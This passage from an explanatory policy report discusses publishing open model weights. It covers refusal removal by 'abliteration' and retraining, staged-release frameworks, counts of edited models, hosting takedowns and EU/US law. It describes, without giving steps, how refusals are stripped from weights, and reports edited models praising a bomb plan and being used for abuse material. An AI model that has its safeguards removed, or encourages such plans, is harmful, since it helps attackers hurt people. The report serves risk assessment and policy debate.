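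The result also depends on the attacker the researchers assumed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. OpenAI assumed an attacker far better equipped than most people who use edited models, which makes the test demanding. The test is still relevant to novices because they can download a model that an expert has modified.

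### What the open-weight framework asks of developers

OpenAI chose its own tests and threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend a procedure that any developer of near-frontier open models could follow, but it has no legal force.

One recommendation is to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of its weights. A developer can assess a closed model as it will run, with its refusals and monitoring in place. An ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in a file that anyone can copy, so open models should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability.

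Developers would decide where that level lies by considering how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement and give no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

Before training, developers should estimate how much more dangerous the planned model would be without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. Before release, developers should simulate tampering, including retraining and edits to weights or activations, and give auditors full access to the model. They should also compare the model with tools that people can already get. They should test again after any material change to the training data, the methods or the model's tools.

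The results place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even in modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

A model qualifies for the green zone only if the risk remains acceptable after someone has removed its refusals. Model B might qualify in the subject its developer tested, if its score stayed low after retraining. Model A probably would not qualify if the knowledge were hazardous and hard to find elsewhere.

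Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Its developer, Z.AI, cited the risk of misuse and first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The example shows that a commercial developer can release a strong open model in stages. However, Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example is not an independent assessment of how well the stages worked.

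Tse and colleagues recommend requiring only light checks for open models well below the closed frontier. Those checks could be inadequate if the frontier itself becomes dangerous, because a model well below it could be dangerous too, and nobody could monitor that model's users the way the provider of a closed model can.

### Edited models in circulation

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those on the site whose makers had removed safeguards by other methods.

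The growth is striking, but the figure of 6,000 probably includes many of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found on the site, so the number of different models is likely smaller. Some services also run edited models for customers, who don't need to download anything.

The number of models listed is a poor measure of harm. Some models have hundreds of thousands of downloads and others hardly any, and people may download a model without using it. Most use is private, and even a record of every question would not show which answers were correct or what people did with them.

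The evidence of how people use edited models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that several people on social media said they used them to write pornography. One person in an extremist chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack, but that model could have been altered in some other way. Security researchers use models that don't refuse requests to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

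Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that some people will modify an open model for criminal purposes and share the result. It does not show how often people use edited chat models for crime, and the lack of measurements is not evidence that the harm is small.

### The case for publishing

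People who favour publishing weights can accept that edited models cause some harm. They ask how much harm a new release would enable beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and books. This added risk, called marginal risk, was central to OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. If a similar open model is already available, refusing to publish another does very little to stop an attacker.

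Withholding the weights would also have drawbacks. It would hinder outside research, including work on refusal. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems to look for weaknesses or respond to an attack. Withholding weights could also limit competition, because few organisations can afford to develop a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of one editing tool told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their advantage would become permanent.

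The argument from added risk has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and society should not allow a score of 65. Developers agree to release a new model only if it scores no more than three points above the best open model. Five releases in a row could each meet this rule and together reach 65. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the last release.

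The benefit to defenders is also uncertain. Zhang notes that a defender must guard every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders may also hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into the systems attackers are most likely to target. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. But security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses may still have an advantage over attackers who rely on open ones. That advantage depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

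### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the subject and the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure comes from an index that combines many tests of general ability.

The gap in hacking ability may be a little wider. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the open model that scored highest on Epoch's cyber index.

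All these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months would then be closer to eight. But people who run private tests on open models often use outside services, which may run the models badly and exaggerate the gap.

On any of these estimates, an open model catches up with today's best closed models within about a year, and someone can then remove its refusals with few resources. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

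The same timing makes OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss a less useful guide to current models. Wallace and colleagues mention that OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. With a lag of four to eight months, open models would have matched its general ability between November 2025 and March 2026. They may still have been weaker in biology, because general ability is averaged over many subjects. But a developer can no longer assume, without testing, that a strong open model is below High, as gpt-oss was.

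### Whether the edit itself adds risk

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method did not substantially change the risks of publishing weights. They thought the risk of misuse might still be relatively low with the models of that time, but warned that it could soon become significant as models improved.

The comparison with retraining is still persuasive because one person can share a retrained model with thousands of others. Skilled attackers probably gained little from a cheaper method.

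Convenience seems to have made some difference, though. According to WXXI News, removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but people can now do it on an inexpensive laptop. The number of edited models grew tenfold in about two years. People would probably have retrained some of these models if they couldn't edit them, so the increase overstates how many models editing added.

A small increase in misuse also matters more when models are more capable. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model if retraining were the only way to remove its refusals, and the edit raises that number to 110. If each person causes one unit of harm, the edit adds 10 units. If a later model lets each person cause 20 units, the edit adds 200. Arditi and colleagues could therefore still be right that the edit adds little to what retraining makes possible, even as the total harm from a release grows. The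 limited capability of 2024 models is no longer a reason to expect that harm to be small.

### Holding back above a threshold

Nobody can recall published weights, so some people favour withholding them, or releasing them in stages, once a model passes some level of dangerous ability. Suppose six months of restricted access would reveal a serious problem in one model out of ten. The restriction would delay nine acceptable models by six months and keep the tenth out of circulation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the tenth model could do and how much people would lose by waiting for the other nine.

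During this time, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, fix faults for everyone at once and let outside auditors examine the weights. Defenders can use the model to find weaknesses and fix them before attackers get a copy. The delay may reduce harm even if the developer eventually publishes the weights.

Critics reply that nobody knows where to set the threshold or how to tell reliably that a model is below it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that applied the threshold strictly might therefore never release any weights. Zhang also reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

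Withholding weights may also achieve little if a rival releases a similar model a month later. The developer that withheld them loses users, and attackers get the capability anyway. This objection is weaker for a developer whose model is well ahead of other open models, because nobody else can immediately release an equivalent. The objection is a reason to apply thresholds to all developers at that level, which would require an agreement among them or a law.

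Restricted access also excludes some of the people open weights would help most. An established security laboratory may pass a developer's checks more easily than a student or a small hospital. Developers can't learn everything people will do with the weights from a trial through a hosted service, because users can't edit the model there. Casper and colleagues still list staged release among the field's open technical problems.

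### Acting on hosts and distributors

Most people who want an edited model can download one from a site such as Hugging Face instead of making it. Hosting sites could therefore reduce access without stopping the original release. Bengio and colleagues say that sites can remove models modified for harmful purposes, and that this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosts could also check who their customers are and monitor use. Unlike a developer's decision about release, these measures can address a problem that appears after publication.

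Removing edited models from hosting sites has limited effect because other copies remain in circulation. The developer quoted by NPR is preparing in case sites do this, and anyone can repeat the edit as long as the original weights are available. Removal therefore works best against people who would not take the trouble to find or make another copy.

Hosts must also decide which models to remove. A model trained to write scams has a clear harmful purpose, but the same model without refusals could serve a criminal, a security researcher or a novelist. Banning every edited model would affect legitimate users, while a ban based on intent would depend largely on how the uploader chose to describe the model. Tse and colleagues note that the original model's conditions of use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

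### Law and policy in the EU and the United States

Current law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do about risk. In a review completed in June 2026, Zhang reports that the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish how they govern and reduce risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, Zhang finds that governments have largely enforced transparency and rarely prescribed particular safeguards.

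The EU expects more from providers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk, including openly licensed ones. Tse and colleagues write that the Code of Practice under the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues, however, describe the Code as non-binding and say that companies choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI are among the signatories.

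People who modify a published model can also acquire duties. According to Tse and colleagues, they become its provider if their changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is debatable whether removing refusals meets this condition. The edit adds no knowledge and usually leaves general ability mostly intact, but it can change how much harm the model helps people do. It is also unsettled who is responsible when someone uses a modified model to cause harm.

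Zhang notes that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration and the UK's AISI have both recognised restrictions on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards. Neither country has a clear mechanism for deciding when to impose these restrictions. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of edited models, and one later said that the ready availability of such material was frightening.

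One country's rules on releasing weights would cover only some of the open-weight models its residents can get. GLM-5.3, the open model at the top of Epoch AI's cyber index, comes from a Chinese company. Americans could still download it if US law prevented American developers from publishing similar models.

### What refusals and warnings still do

Refusals remain useful even though people can remove them. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. A company that builds a homework assistant on an open model normally keeps the model's refusals, as does someone who downloads the model to summarise letters. In such cases, refusals can prevent accidents and discourage people acting on impulse.

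Refusals can help even when the information is easy to find elsewhere, because they also avoid encouraging the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist who studies terrorism, told NPR that he worried about the cheerful tone of some edited models, which praise a plan to build a bomb as a great idea. He feared the effect on someone with no other social contact.

Developers should keep measuring refusal rates, which are useful evidence of how an unmodified model treats ordinary users. But a high refusal rate should not lower their estimate of what an attacker could do with the weights.

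Residual warnings should count for even less in a release decision, because an answer with a warning can still contain the dangerous content. Suppose an edited model fully answers 80 of 100 dangerous requests and adds a warning to 30 of those answers. An assessor who counted every answer with a warning as safe would report 50 harmful answers instead of 80.

Warnings are also unreliable, since the cheerful replies that Hunter described suggest that some edited models may encourage a dangerous plan instead.
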